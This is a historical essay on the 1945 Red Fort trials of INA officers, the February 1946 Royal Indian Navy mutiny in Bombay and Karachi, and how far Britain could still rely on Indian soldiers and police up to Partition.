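Shah Nawaz was a Muslim, Sahgal a Hindu and Dhillon a Sikh, so each of the main communities in the army had a man on trial. The Tribune's *How a court martial hastened Independence* calls this choice of defendants a "Himalayan blunder". *Sentiments and Patriotism* (Kuracina, 2009) explains the practical reason for it. Shah Nawaz had led an INA division in which the other two commanded regiments, and men in that division had been executed for trying to desert to the British. Prosecutors could therefore add murder to the charge of treason, and they hoped that evidence of brutality would reduce public sympathy.

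The main charge was waging war against the King under Section 121 of the Indian Penal Code, punishable by death or life imprisonment. Four British and three Indian officers made up the court. According to The Better India, the prosecution argued that treason could not give anyone rights, and that a man who obeyed a traitor's order was himself a traitor.

Bhulabhai Desai, a Congress politician and lawyer, led the defence and spoke for ten hours over two days. According to Fay, Desai accepted that ten villagers who declared war on Britain would simply be rebels, but argued that the INA was the organised army of a provisional government, which Bose had proclaimed in 1943. He said the court therefore had to decide, as a question of fact, whether that government had enough people, resources and organisation to make war. If it did, he argued, its soldiers had the rights of belligerents even though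 they had lost.

Desai backed this up with precedents. The American South's soldiers had not stood trial for their lives after losing their war. Several governments in exile had operated from wartime England without holding any of their territory. General Eisenhower had warned the Germans to treat the French Resistance as a fighting force, and Desai asked why Indians should not be treated the same way.

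Desai also had to address the oath the three men had sworn as officers. He argued that an Englishman could be loyal to king and country at once, but an Indian might have to choose between them. He recited the American Declaration of Independence to the court to show that "men of honour" had chosen their country. Mukherjee's *The "Right to Wage War" against Empire* treats the trial as a key moment in the anticolonial criticism of international law, because the defence asked for recognition that Asian wars against European rulers could be lawful.

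The governments in exile were one of the weaker precedents, because Britain recognised them and they had ruled their countries before the Germans came, whereas Bose's government depended on Japan and only the Axis side recognised it. The more immediate problem for commanders was that Indian officers still in service owed the same allegiance as the defendants had. Any who found Desai's argument convincing might conclude that they too could put India first.

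On 31 December the court found all three guilty of waging war. It convicted only Shah Nawaz on the murder charge, according to Asian Review of Books' *The Trial that Shook Britain*. It sentenced the three men to transportation for life, cashiering (dismissal in disgrace), and the loss of pay and allowances. On 3 January 1946 Auchinleck remitted the transportation and confirmed the rest, as Otago Daily Times' *Sentence Remitted* (1946) reported, and the men went free the same day. The court had imposed a heavy sentence, though some later accounts suggest that it was unwilling to do so.

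### Congress, the elections and the Calcutta riots

Congress had opposed Bose's methods during the war. In 1942 Jawaharlal Nehru, a Congress leader and later India's first prime minister, said he would fight Bose if Bose came to India with the Japanese. But in September 1945 the party set up a committee, which included Nehru, to defend the INA men. Elections were approaching, and most Congress leaders had spent much of the war in prison. Kuracina argues that the INA gave Congress a patriotic cause with appeal across India, which could compete with the Muslim League's equally emotional campaign for Pakistan. Nehru even considered running Shah Nawaz as a candidate.

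Gandhi, who had preached non-violence for decades, wrote to a British official in October 1945 that "India adores these men". Almost every party apart from the Communists joined in praising them, each for its own motives. Ghosh notes that before the trials began, the army had released about 11,000 INA soldiers, who spread stories of the INA's heroism all over the country.

The shared cause brought Congress few Muslim votes. Congress won 59.8 per cent of all votes for the central assembly but only 4.6 per cent of the Muslim vote, and the Muslim League won every seat reserved for Muslims.

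Protests over the trials turned into anti-British riots in Calcutta in November 1945, during the first court martial, and again in February 1946. For a time, Hindus and Muslims rioted on the same side, which Ghosh thinks was what the British least wanted. The director of the Intelligence Bureau reported posters threatening to kill twenty English people for every INA man executed.

The February riots followed the conviction of Captain Abdul Rashid, a Muslim officer whose defence the League had taken up. He said he had joined the INA so that Muslims would have arms against a Japanese-backed plan for Hindu rule, a very different motive from the one Congress was celebrating.

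Ghosh argues that both outbreaks forced the government to modify its policy on the INA. The change after the first outbreak is fairly easy to see, because only the first trial included a treason charge and later trials dealt with brutality. A minister told the Commons on 18 February that courts martial had so far convicted one man of gross brutality, with about 20 more cases expected (Hansard, 1946).

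### What Auchinleck knew about army opinion

Ghosh supposes that when Auchinleck chose to hold the trials in public, he expected loyal Indian officers to approve. This was a sensible guess in October 1945, since JOSH had been reporting to headquarters that the troops held the INA in contempt. During the trial, however, a special organisation Auchinleck had set up at headquarters began to report what Indian officers really thought.

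By late November he was much less sure. He told the viceroy, Lord Wavell, that he did not think any senior British officer knew "the real feeling among the Indian ranks" about the INA. He saw growing sympathy for it and a tendency to overlook its brutalities and the oath its members had broken. On 1 January 1946, the day after the verdict, he sent a confidential note to commanding officers in all three services, warning of "a period of strain and upheaval".

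Auchinleck gave his fullest explanation in a secret six-page paper to his senior commanders. Scroll.in dates it to 12 February and describes it as a reply to British officers who resented his handling of the trial. He wrote that the vast majority of Indians in the army were glad of the result, apart from a few former prisoners whom the INA had mistreated. He thought enforcing the sentence would have led to chaos in the country and probably to "mutiny and dissension in the army culminating in its dissolution". He partly blamed the British for confining Indian officers to separate units, paying them less and often treating them rudely.

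His prediction of mutiny is striking coming from a commander-in-chief, but he was writing to readers who disliked a decision he had already made, so he had an obvious reason to stress how bad the alternative would have been. Nobody could test the prediction, because he never gave the order that might have set off the mutiny. His special organisation presumably gave him better information than most British officers had, though it is unclear how it found out what the men thought.

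Other reports of army feeling rested on weaker evidence. Lieutenant General Francis Tuker, who ran Eastern Command, thought that the Sandhurst-trained Indian officers agreed with the British, while the rest saw the INA men as patriots who deserved lenient treatment. Ghosh applied Tuker's impression to the whole officer corps and concluded that about 76 in every 80 Indian officers opposed the prosecution. But nobody had polled them, and an officer could easily accept that a trial was necessary and still hope for a light sentence. When Ghosh put the estimate to Auchinleck years later, Auchinleck sent him the 1946 paper, which gives no such number.

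Some servicemen also reportedly acted in support of the accused. In November 1945 a Calcutta newspaper reported that Indian airmen stationed in the city had given money to the defence fund and protested against the trial. After the three men were released, the governor of the Punjab told Wavell that soldiers were attending meetings in their honour while in uniform, as The Tribune recounts. Neither report shows how many servicemen were involved. Nehru claimed that the three went free because the Indian Army had demanded it, but he had a strong interest in saying so.

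A man who went to a meeting or gave money showed sympathy, but he could still obey his next order. The clearest breach of duty was the repeated leaking of secret decisions about the INA to the public. Tuker inferred that at least one leak could only have come from an Indian officer on the staff. If he was right, that officer had put the INA's cause ahead of his orders. None of these reports describes a unit of the Indian Army refusing an order because of the trials, and reinforced police and troops brought the February riots under control.

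Auchinleck's paper concerned one especially provocative order, the punishment of three men whom much of the country regarded as heroes. Fay argues that headquarters concluded the army was becoming unreliable and that this made prompt independence inevitable, which is a broader conclusion than Auchinleck had drawn from the trials. Most soldiers might have carried on as usual even if the three had been punished. But Auchinleck had admitted that he could not read their mood, and if soldiers watch one another before acting, as in Granovetter's model, a few refusals could have led many men who merely sympathised to refuse too.

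### Did leniency keep the army together?

The British officers who objected to the remission had a reasonable case. In July 1944, headquarters had decided against offering INA men a general pardon because it believed its own soldiers wanted to fight them and because it did not want to look soft. Eighteen months later, soldiers who had stayed loyal saw men who had fought against them go home to garlands and cheering crowds. The three defendants told a crowd in Delhi that their release was "a victory for the country". More unrest followed, including a naval mutiny whose leaders demanded freedom for the remaining INA prisoners. Observers could have concluded that the government had given way under pressure.

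However, the February riots in Calcutta are poor evidence that leniency caused the trouble. They broke out over Rashid, whom the army had imprisoned, so punishment was at least as capable of starting a riot. Auchinleck had feared that the army might break up if he enforced the earlier sentence. He did not enforce it, and the army held together in January. That is consistent with his account, but the army might also have obeyed him if he had enforced the sentence.

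By confirming the cashiering, he also kept the rule that an officer who changed sides lost his commission. Willett notes that the armies of independent India and Pakistan later excluded many INA volunteers. The new governments therefore seem to have seen some value in the rule too, even though Indian politicians had praised these men in public.

By January, leniency was probably the safer choice. Even if Auchinleck had exaggerated the danger, remitting the sentence lost him some authority and the goodwill of some British officers, whereas enforcing it could have lost him the army if he was right. He had more options in the autumn, before he held a public treason trial at the Red Fort in a country that had only just learned the INA existed. Trying the brutality cases first might have drawn less sympathy for the accused, although the reaction to Rashid's conviction suggests that, at least by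 February, even those cases could bring crowds into the streets.

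## What happened in the Royal Indian Navy mutiny of February 1946?

British servicemen carried out the first large mutiny of 1946 in India. On 22 January, airmen of the Royal Air Force (RAF) near Karachi refused to prepare their kit for inspection, and went on parade in working khaki instead of their best blue uniforms. The war had been over for five months, and they complained that demobilisation was too slow and that American soldiers were travelling in ships that could have taken them home. Similar refusals, lasting between three and eleven days, followed at about 60 stations as far apart as Gibraltar and Singapore. Nearly 50,000 men took part.

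The government said it did not have enough ships. Papers released later suggest that it also wanted to keep British forces in India in case of unrest. Those forces were now refusing orders themselves, whereas the formula for usable force assumes that all metropolitan troops obey.

The RAF court-martialled some of the airmen. The viceroy, Lord Wavell, thought they had "got away with what was really a mutiny". On 24 February he told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that their example was partly responsible for the trouble in the Indian navy. Indian servicemen probably noticed the British strikes, but some Indians had protested without that example. A Bombay newspaper, the Free Press Journal, had reported a hunger strike by Indian airmen on 7 January, two weeks before the British strikes began.

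### HMIS Talwar and Commander King

The Royal Indian Navy (RIN) had mainly British officers and Indian ratings (sailors below officer rank). Naval Historical Review puts its strength at 1,846 in September 1939 and 30,748 by the end of the war, a faster expansion than even the army's. After Japan surrendered, the navy gathered thousands of ratings in Bombay to await discharge, many of them in crowded quarters with little to do.

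HMIS (His Majesty's Indian Ship) Talwar was a signals school on shore at Bombay. Most of its ratings had finished secondary school or attended college, while ordinary seamen tended to come from peasant families. The school was also short of officers. Pramod Kapoor's *1946 Royal Indian Navy Mutiny* describes the evidence Lieutenant S. N. Kohli gave to the official Commission of Enquiry later that year. Kohli, an instructor who eventually became head of the Indian Navy, said Talwar had 1,150 ratings and just ten executive officers, less than half the number it needed.

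The ratings complained about their food, their pay and having to hand back their uniforms on discharge. Vice Admiral John Godfrey, who commanded the RIN, acknowledged to the commission that his men earned less than Royal Navy sailors for the same work and resented the colour bar in South African ports (*Indian Navy*, Greymouth Evening Star, 1946). Indian officers had grievances too. According to Dawn (1946), the first witness said that only 66 of 1,500 Indian applicants had received regular commissions, while 40 were to go to British officers.

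One lieutenant described an Indian signalman in the Persian Gulf who reported three suspected German submarines. When the local headquarters learned that he was Indian, it replied that nobody should rely much on his report. Three ships sank in the area that night.

Balai Chandra Dutt, a telegraphist at Talwar, had enlisted at 17 by concealing his age. He served in Burma and the North Atlantic, according to Global Maritime History. In late 1945 he and about 20 other operators formed a secret group, the Azad Hindis or "free Indians", with perhaps a dozen sympathisers. On 1 December, when Talwar was due to open to the public, they scattered burnt flags over the parade ground and painted "Quit India" on the walls. The officers cleaned up and punished nobody. On 2 February guards caught Dutt with glue and stickers just before a visit by a senior commander. According to Kapoor, the items officers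 found in his locker included two diaries, a copy of the INA pledge and a receipt for 206 rupees from an INA relief fund.

Six days later Talwar's commanding officer, Commander Frederick King, confronted ratings he suspected of whistling at servicewomen. According to FORCE's *How arrogance and indifference of the naval leadership led to the uprising*, they did not stand or salute, and he called them "sons of coolies" and worse. King later denied using foul language, though he admitted to the commission that he sometimes used words "which are not in the dictionary".

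Fourteen ratings complained about King. Higher authority passed the complaint back to him, and he told the men to withdraw it or face serious consequences. Hansard records Attlee telling the Commons on 22 February that nobody had put forward any of the mutineers' claims before the mutiny. He seems to have been misinformed on this point.

### The mutiny spreads through Bombay

On 17 February ratings at Talwar refused their dinner. The next morning, everyone below the rank of petty officer refused duty and demanded that a political leader come to speak to them. The navy sent Captain Inigo-Jones, whom one rating later described to the commission as the "Butcher of the RIN", to replace King. An Indian officer, Commander S. G. Karmarkar, arrived the following day.

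By then the mutiny had reached the naval depot at Castle Barracks and ships in the harbour. Ratings went from ship to ship persuading others to join, and the signallers used their radios to reach naval stations as far away as Aden and Bahrain. On many ships the men pulled down the British ensign and hoisted the flags of Congress, the Muslim League and the Communist Party together.

Some of the sailors went into the city carrying hockey sticks and crowbars, and a crowd burned an American flag. *Mutiny in India! (1946)*, a collection of newspaper reports from those days, reports that three British servicemen and five policemen were injured on the 19th, and gives an unofficial estimate that 7,000 men had stopped work by noon.

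That afternoon ships and shore establishments elected representatives to a Naval Central Strike Committee. Its president was M. S. Khan, a signalman at Talwar, and many members were under 25. Fourteen delegates took a list of demands to Rear Admiral Arthur Rattray, the flag officer at Bombay. Attlee's summary of the list included faster demobilisation, better Indian food, Royal Navy pay, disciplinary action against King and the right to keep their uniforms. The delegates also wanted a national leader to take part in settling every point.

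The committee also demanded the release of INA men and other political prisoners, and the withdrawal of Indian forces from Indonesia and Egypt. The ratings believed that in Indonesia they would be helping the Dutch recover a colony. No admiral in Bombay could have granted these demands, and Kapoor says they made it harder to negotiate over the others. Godfrey did offer better food on the evening of the 20th, which reportedly baffled the men.

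Rattray had wanted to negotiate, but Godfrey and Auchinleck opposed it, and the viceroy's council decided to accept only unconditional surrender. On 20 February Lieutenant General Rob Lockhart of Southern Command took charge of all forces in Bombay. Rattray ordered the ratings back to their quarters by half past three, and troops surrounded the naval districts.

### Castle Barracks, 21 February

Castle Barracks usually held about 900 ratings, according to Heritage Times. On 21 February the ratings there exchanged rifle fire with soldiers of the Mahratta Light Infantry, an Indian regiment, and the army drove back an attempt to break out into the city. Open Magazine's *The Last Mutiny*, which draws on Kapoor's research, describes seven hours of gun battles. Nehru thought people had exaggerated the fighting because the sound of guns made them imagine a pitched battle in the harbour.

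Each side claimed that the other had forced it to fight. Ahmed Brohi, joint secretary of the strike committee, told the commission that the men took up arms because the authorities had cut off their food and water. Godfrey had also threatened in a broadcast to destroy the navy if necessary. He replied that he had been addressing men who already had their guns trained on barracks and other buildings. Even Karmarkar, who largely supported the British officers, conceded that the threat had a bad effect.

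Some of the ships had four-inch guns that could have wrecked the waterfront. Accounts differ on whether any ship fired at the troops. Brohi said somebody on shore had signalled the ships to open fire, and that "terrible havoc" would have followed if the crews had believed the signals came from their own leaders. The committee ordered a ceasefire at about four in the afternoon, and Royal Marines took the barracks that evening.

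### HMIS Hindustan at Karachi

The mutiny at Karachi started with a more limited complaint. On 20 February about a dozen ratings left HMIS Hindustan, an old sloop, and refused to return unless the navy transferred certain officers. Men from other units joined them during the day. That night ratings seized the ship, and about 1,500 more took over the training schools on Manora Island, at the harbour entrance. When British patrol boats fired on launches carrying ratings to the mainland, Hindustan fired back.

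British troops and police blocked the bridges into the city to keep the sailors and civilians apart. On the morning of the 22nd, Commodore Curtis went aboard Hindustan to offer safe conduct to anyone who left by nine o'clock. The authorities had timed the ultimatum for low tide, when the ship's gunners would have a poor view of the shore. Nobody accepted. Snipers fired at the men on deck, the sailors fired back with light cannon, and the army shelled the ship with mortars and field guns. A turret exploded and set the ship on fire. Hindustan surrendered just before eleven.

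### Patel, Jinnah and the surrender

The ratings had asked for a national leader and got Vallabhbhai Patel, who was running Congress affairs in Bombay. He had been in touch with the governor since the start and wanted the mutiny over quickly. Aruna Asaf Ali, a socialist in Congress, supported the men's demands and telegraphed Nehru to come to Bombay. Patel was furious with her and, according to Open Magazine, advised Nehru to stay away.

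On 22 February Patel told Khan and other members of the strike committee to surrender unconditionally. He promised that Congress would make sure nobody suffered for taking part. When Khan asked for this in writing, Patel lost his temper and said that a man who did not trust his word could not trust his writing either. Muhammad Ali Jinnah, the leader of the Muslim League, promised to help the men obtain redress and appealed to Muslims in particular to stop the strike. The committee announced the surrender on the 23rd. Khan said they were surrendering to India and not to the British.

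Auchinleck had made no such promise. He ruled out collective punishment in a broadcast on the 25th, but said he would punish ringleaders convicted individually (quoted by Attlee in the Commons, Hansard). The next day Nehru admitted to a huge crowd that Congress could not keep its guarantee. The navy eventually dismissed 476 men.

Patel told the same meeting that the ratings' conduct had been hooliganism, while Nehru said the armed forces had every right to revolt against a foreign ruler. Gandhi said that if the men had mutinied over grievances, they should have waited for political leaders to guide them, and that if they had mutinied for India's freedom, they were "doubly wrong".

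According to Kapoor, Congress was cautious because it expected to take power soon and saw no use in a rebellion. British ministers were due to arrive in March for negotiations. Congress leaders presumably also had doubts about inheriting a navy that obeyed a strike committee. The Communist Party, which had no comparable hope of taking office, called a general strike in Bombay for 22 February.

Open Magazine argues that the ratings almost succeeded and failed for lack of political support. This seems doubtful, because by the time they surrendered they had lost Castle Barracks and Hindustan, and British warships were on their way. More support from Congress might have prolonged the mutiny and brought larger crowds into the streets, but the ratings had no means of holding Bombay against an army that still obeyed orders.

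### Did soldiers refuse to fire on the sailors?

The British used both Indian and British troops to end the mutiny. The Mahratta Light Infantry and the Royal Marines carried out the early operations in Bombay. On 22 February, battalions of the Essex, Queen's and Border regiments arrived from Poona with an armoured regiment, followed by British anti-tank gunners from Jubbulpore. The RAF flew bombers low over the harbour, and the cruiser HMS Glasgow led several smaller warships towards the city.

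At Castle Barracks in Bombay, Indian infantry exchanged fire with Indian sailors. Popular accounts often say that Indian or Gurkha soldiers refused to fire on the ratings, but this fighting makes that hard to accept as a general claim about Bombay. The Indian Express, which had no obvious reason to flatter the army, also reported on 25 February that large contingents of British and Indian troops had taken up positions across the city.

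What happened at Karachi is less clear. Unconfirmed reports said that many Indian soldiers there would not fire. The army relied mainly on British troops, including paratroopers and the Black Watch, a Scottish regiment. Indian units may have refused, or commanders may have kept them back rather than test whether they would fire. A refusal by an Indian battalion would normally have had visible consequences. After the refusal at Peshawar in 1930, the army disarmed the battalion and court-martialled 17 men. Without a named unit, a date and a record of what happened to the men afterwards, the reports of a refusal at Karachi are best treated as rumour.

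If Indian units were held back at Karachi because of doubts about their loyalty, the government lost the use of them even though they had not refused orders, as it had with most of the battalion at Peshawar.

### How many mutinied, and how many died?

Nobody seems to have made a reliable count of the mutineers. Attlee's figure of 7,000, from official reports, covered Bombay on 20 February. Adding about 1,500 men at Karachi, 150 at Madras and 120 on HMIS Hooghly at Calcutta brings the total to nearly 9,000, and several other ships and stations also stopped work. The Statesman newspaper reported fewer than 12,000 in a headline on the 23rd. The total many historians give, somewhat above 10,000, is therefore plausible and would be about a third of the navy's strength at the end of the war.

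Naval Historical Review instead gives more than 20,000 ratings, 78 ships and 20 shore establishments, but cites no source. Open Magazine, reviewing Kapoor's book, gives similar numbers. Twenty thousand would be about 65 per cent of the navy's wartime peak, and a larger share of its strength in February, because demobilisation had already reduced the force. The figure may count everyone serving in the affected units, including men who had little choice about joining the mutiny.

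The ship totals are hard to compare because they cover different things. The figures of 56 and 66 combine ships with shore establishments, whereas 78 is for ships alone. The 56 may refer only to Bombay, since some accounts list 45 warships and 10 to 12 shore establishments there. In other accounts, the ratings seized only 22 ships around Bombay, and an MP quoted in Hansard cited reports of 24 on the 21st. Some writers presumably included landing craft and other small vessels that others left out.

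The commission reported that the navy had nine ratings and one officer killed, and 41 ratings and one officer wounded. It listed another 34 men as missing and treated them as deserters. Reuter's report of January 1947, *Indian Naval Mutiny*, gives the same number of dead. Kapoor suspects the real total was higher. He could be right, because estimates for Karachi alone range from 8 to 14 dead.

Far more civilians died than sailors, mostly in Bombay. Rioting began there on the night of the 21st and was worst over the next two days. Police and soldiers fired repeatedly into the crowds. The Indian Express reported 60 killed on the 22nd, and by the 24th it had raised the number to 210. Attlee's official figures two days later were 223 dead and 1,037 injured in Bombay, seven dead in Karachi and one in Madras. On the official count, about one in 24 of the dead belonged to the navy. Open Magazine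 puts the number killed in Bombay at close to 400 but gives no source for the figure.

It is unclear how many rioters were acting in support of the ratings. The Communist strike brought many people onto the streets, and crowds attacked police stations and post offices. They also looted or destroyed nine banks and 32 government grain and cloth shops, at a time when food was short. The historian Daniel Spence argues that organised criminals played a notable part in the rioting.

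### Was it planned?

In Kapoor's account, the mutiny was part of the struggle for independence and had been planned since the end of 1945. The planners met in the Bombay flat of P. N. Nair, a former welfare officer at Talwar, and his wife Kusum, a journalist. Kapoor says the couple chose the leaders, including Dutt and Khan. Dutt's diary mentioned visits to an "HQ" and a "Whisp Camp", which he said meant a whispering campaign to educate other ratings. He told the commission that "HQ" meant the Communist Party's office, but Kapoor believes it was the flat.

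The Commission of Enquiry, made up of three Indian judges, a British admiral and a British general of the Indian Army, disagreed. Its members heard 229 witnesses between April and June 1946 and concluded that no outside organisation had arranged the mutiny and that it never became a political revolt. They thought the basic cause was service grievances that officers had left unresolved and politics had made worse. They also blamed King's indecision and Rattray's failure to isolate Talwar.

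Many of the witnesses had an interest in how the mutiny was explained. Ratings who had lost their careers had reason to emphasise bad food and insults, and the Nairs could hardly admit to organising a mutiny. Godfrey blamed agitators, which drew attention away from his own officers. He asked how the men could have had party flags ready if nobody had planned the mutiny. An Indian lieutenant answered that the ratings had made them on board from pieces of other flags.

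The report also suited the authorities when they published it in January 1947, because Congress politicians had joined the government and did not want to celebrate indiscipline. Still, the commission included two senior British officers and could easily have blamed outside agitators, but it criticised the navy instead. This makes its finding that there was no plot fairly credible.

Kapoor and the commission may disagree less than they seem to. The Azad Hindis clearly prepared for trouble at Talwar, and Dutt and his friends took up the bad food as a grievance. But Dutt was under arrest when the mutiny began, and a group of 30 or so could not have ordered thousands of men on other ships to follow.

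The commission and the nationalists also agreed about the INA's influence. The commission thought glorification of the INA had unsettled servicemen more than anything else. Basant Singh, a rating held in a detention camp, said sailors had grown jealous of INA men because the public worshipped them and dismissed the sailors as "British stooges". The officers who had objected to the leniency after the Red Fort trial worried about rewarding disloyalty, and Singh's evidence suggests that public contempt for loyal servicemen had a similar effect.

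### Different ships, different reasons

Spence questions whether any one explanation fits the whole navy. Much of what historians know about the ratings' motives comes from Talwar, partly because Dutt wrote a memoir. But Talwar was unusual, because its men were better educated than most and had been hearing nationalist propaganda for months. At Karachi, the first men to leave Hindustan wanted to get rid of particular officers.

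The crews of seven minesweepers in the Andaman Sea had no contact with the mutineers and heard about events in Bombay mostly from their own officers. The flotilla's commander expressed sympathy with the men's "legitimate aspirations" and asked them to keep order. Further announcements made the crews more suspicious, and rumours spread. All seven ships stopped work on 23 February, the day the strike committee in Bombay gave up.

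Something similar may have happened at the naval school at Jamnagar. Godfrey had praised it in a broadcast for staying loyal, which reportedly angered the ratings. Three days after the surrender in Bombay, Attlee told the Commons that some men at Jamnagar were not performing their duties.

The frigate HMIS Shamsher was in Bombay harbour when the mutiny began and did not join it. The navy was using it as a trial of Indian command. On the evening of 18 February its captain, Lieutenant Krishnan, used a diversionary signal to take the ship out of the harbour. One of his officers, Sub-Lieutenant R. K. S. Ghandhi, objected. Krishnan then gave a speech appealing to the crew as a fellow Indian and persuaded them to keep obeying.

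Having more Indian officers might not have prevented the mutiny. At Talwar, the ratings jeered at Kohli and another Indian lieutenant sent to calm them, though one witness thought that two other Indian officers, whom the men trusted, would have done better. Krishnan's crew stayed obedient, but he left before the mutiny had spread to the ships, so they did not see their neighbours join one after another. In Granovetter's model, that alone might have been enough to keep them obedient. With only one ship as evidence, we cannot tell how much of the crew's obedience was due to Krishnan's nationality and how much to his timing.

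### The airmen and the signallers

Airmen of the Royal Indian Air Force also went on strike in February. In Bombay about 1,000 of them marched in support of the ratings and drew up their own demands, including pay equal to the RAF's. Some reportedly refused to transport British troops or to fly bombers over the harbour. If so, they came closer to obstructing efforts to suppress the mutiny than any soldiers are known to have done. Airmen in the Punjab struck on 22 February, warned the government against shooting Indians and called for the release of INA prisoners.

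Trouble in the Indian Army worried the government more, because it depended on the army to control everyone else. A unit of the Indian Pioneers, who were labour troops, mutinied in Calcutta in early February. About 1,600 electrical and mechanical engineers at Avadi, near Madras, announced they would refuse orders. Later in the month, signallers mutinied at a training centre at Jubbulpore, in central India.

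None of these men were infantry. The signallers at Jubbulpore had the same trade as the ratings at Talwar, and probably similar education and access to news. The army's fighting regiments were different, and one of them had just fought the sailors at Castle Barracks.

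## How far could Britain still count on Indian soldiers, police and officials in 1946 and 1947?

Britain governed India through the Indian Army, the provincial police and the Indian Civil Service (ICS), the small senior corps of officials who ran the districts and ministries. These weakened at different rates. The army's infantry obeyed orders throughout the naval mutiny and mostly did so during the religious killings that followed. The police became unreliable sooner, at least where the violence was worst. ICS officials were tired, and the service had stopped recruiting.

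Ministers in London were unsure whether they could rely on the Indian Army. Marston's *The Indian Army and the End of the Raj* opens with two remarks by Attlee. In December 1945 he told Lord Pethick-Lawrence, the Secretary of State for India, that an armed insurrection would be manageable if the Indian Army did its duty, but that "the picture would be very different" if it did not. Later he told the Chiefs of Staff that Britain lacked the force to hold India against a widespread guerrilla movement, and that it was "doubtful if we could keep the Indian troops loyal".

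### Why Marston thinks the army held

The military historian Daniel Marston argues that the Indian Army stayed disciplined to the end because of its experience in the Second World War. The defeats of 1942 in Malaya and Burma forced it to retrain its men and commission more Indians. They also brought the Japanese to India's border, so many soldiers concluded that they were defending India, whoever commanded them. There had been 3,000 desertions in the Punjab by March 1943, but the rate then fell sharply. (Some deserters may have enlisted several times under different names to collect the signing bonus.) The army went on to win, and Indian officers began to command British ones.

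Marston believes Indian soldiers came out of the war proud of an army that did not take sides between religions. The government had once kept soldiers from different communities apart because it feared that a common spirit would spread mutiny. If Marston is right, such a spirit helped hold the army together in 1947.

He also says that officers and men knew independence was coming and wanted to help India reach it with a professional army. This makes his evidence harder to apply to British rule, because a soldier with that outlook could loyally obey a British general in 1947, when the British were leaving, and still be unwilling to hold the country down for another ten years.

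British military intelligence seems to have been less confident than Marston. In The Asian Age's *The INA and Independence*, the retired Indian Lieutenant General Sinha recalls joining the Military Operations Directorate in August 1946 as one of the first three Indians posted there. His British predecessor, who was in a hurry to get home, handed him the key to the secret files, two of which were marked "not for Indian eyes".

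One file held a paper by the director of military intelligence on the army's loyalty. As Sinha remembers it, the paper emphasized the army's wartime growth, including a rise in the number of Indian officers from 450 to 12,000. The new men had been exposed to the independence movement, and Britain was too exhausted to deal with another revolt like that of 1857. The second file, "Operation Gondola", was a plan to escort British civilians from remote areas into camps.

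The army's growth could be measured, although Sinha's figure of 12,000 Indian officers is well above the official count of 8,340 for September 1945. The paper inferred from that growth that the soldiers had become less loyal. Sinha's summary, written decades later, gives no sign that anyone had surveyed the men or counted refusals. The evacuation plan is also weak evidence, since a careful staff might prepare one for a danger it thought unlikely.

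### Whom would the soldiers fire on?

An Indian soldier's loyalty could depend on whom he was ordered to fire on. He might fire on a nationalist crowd but refuse to fire on people of his own religion or on other Indian servicemen.

The British had the most evidence about how Indian troops would act against nationalist crowds, whom they had fired on in 1942. In February 1946 the governor of Bengal reported that the riots in Calcutta were beyond "the available civil resources", according to Papers Past's *Troops Necessary*, and he brought in strong military forces, which restored order. After Congress joined an interim government in Delhi in September 1946, soldiers sent against rioters were serving ministers led by Nehru, so the question of whether they would act for the British against nationalists hardly arose. Nobody found out whether the army would have helped to arrest the Congress leaders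 again, as it had in 1942. The nearest thing to a professional estimate is probably Auchinleck's warning about a different order, in which he predicted mutiny if he enforced the INA sentences.

For fellow servicemen the evidence comes mainly from one day, when Indian infantry fought the sailors at Castle Barracks.

From August 1946 the army's main task was to stop Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs from killing one another in what officials called "communal" violence. It began on a large scale in Calcutta, where Wavell recorded 4,400 dead, 16,000 injured and more than 100,000 homeless (Chawla, *Wavell's Breakdown Plan, 1945-47*). Killing followed in Bombay, Bihar and elsewhere.

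Serious rioting reached the Punjab, the army's main recruiting ground, on 4 March 1947. It started in Lahore and spread to Amritsar, Multan and Rawalpindi, then into the villages. By the evening of 16 March officials had verified 1,046 deaths, a count they knew to be incomplete (Hansard, 1947). Indian troops had suffered three injuries, to one officer and two other ranks, and British troops had suffered none.

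One MP asked why the army had used British rather than Indian troops at Amritsar. The minister replied that an Indian company was already there, that the two British battalions had been the easiest to reach, and that the local commander chose which troops to use. He had given a similar answer about the January riots in Bombay, saying that British troops were those "most readily available" (Hansard). This may well have been true, but a government that distrusted its Indian battalions would hardly have admitted it to the Commons. The injury figures do not settle the matter either, because they do not show whether soldiers fired on rioters of every religion alike.

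Chawla quotes another historian, Noor-ul-Haq, who thought that communal feeling in the armed forces had grown very strong by January 1947. This was to be expected when soldiers' own villages were in danger. It did not necessarily change what they did on duty, and their conduct was tested most severely in August.

### The Punjab Boundary Force

On 3 June 1947 the last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, announced a plan to divide British India into India and Pakistan. The new border would run through the Punjab and split the homeland of the Sikhs. That month arsonists were burning Lahore and Amritsar, and both Nehru and Jinnah wanted martial law. The Punjab's governor, Sir Evan Jenkins, replied that troops could not prevent "cloak and dagger operations" of this kind (Outlook India's *While Riots Rage*). He was judging the task more than the men, since even a loyal battalion that could clear a street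 could not watch every roof at night.

Mountbatten told the commander-in-chief to plan for trouble along the border, and on 1 August the army set up the Punjab Boundary Force under Major General Rees. Serious disorder broke out in Lahore within days. On 12 August the governor reported that the force's strength was "not adequate to present and future tasks" (*Constitutional Relations Between Britain and India*, the official collection of documents on the transfer of power).

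Lieutenant General Tuker put the force at almost two and a half divisions. In a passage reprinted in Punjab Partition's *Were these horrors not preventable*, he doubted that anyone could have found more soldiers in all India, except perhaps some tanks from the south. He believed British troops would have had a great moral effect in the cities, but thought them too young and inexperienced to use outside the towns. Under Britain's agreement with the two new governments, however, British troops could act after independence only if the disorder directly threatened European lives or property. In the formula for usable force, M had fallen to zero for this purpose, and stopping the violence depended entirely on Indian soldiers from the communities that were killing each other.

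In June Major General Bruce, who commanded the Lahore area, had told the press that a soldier must be impartial even when the victims or attackers were his friends or relations. The soldiers had little help from the police or civil administration, which had largely stopped working across much of northern India. A jemadar (a junior Indian officer) on leave at Jullundur wrote that everyone there was "at liberty to kill as many [people] as he likes".

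Kirpal Singh, who edited documents on the partition of the Punjab, wrote that the force had little success because it "was infected with communalism". Brigadier Bristow, who served in the Punjab that August, said that "the reliability of the troops varied". Marston, who quotes both, accepts that some soldiers showed bias, but he regards the incidents as isolated and finds it surprising that there were so few. He adds that some of the army's later critics had tried to undermine it at the time.

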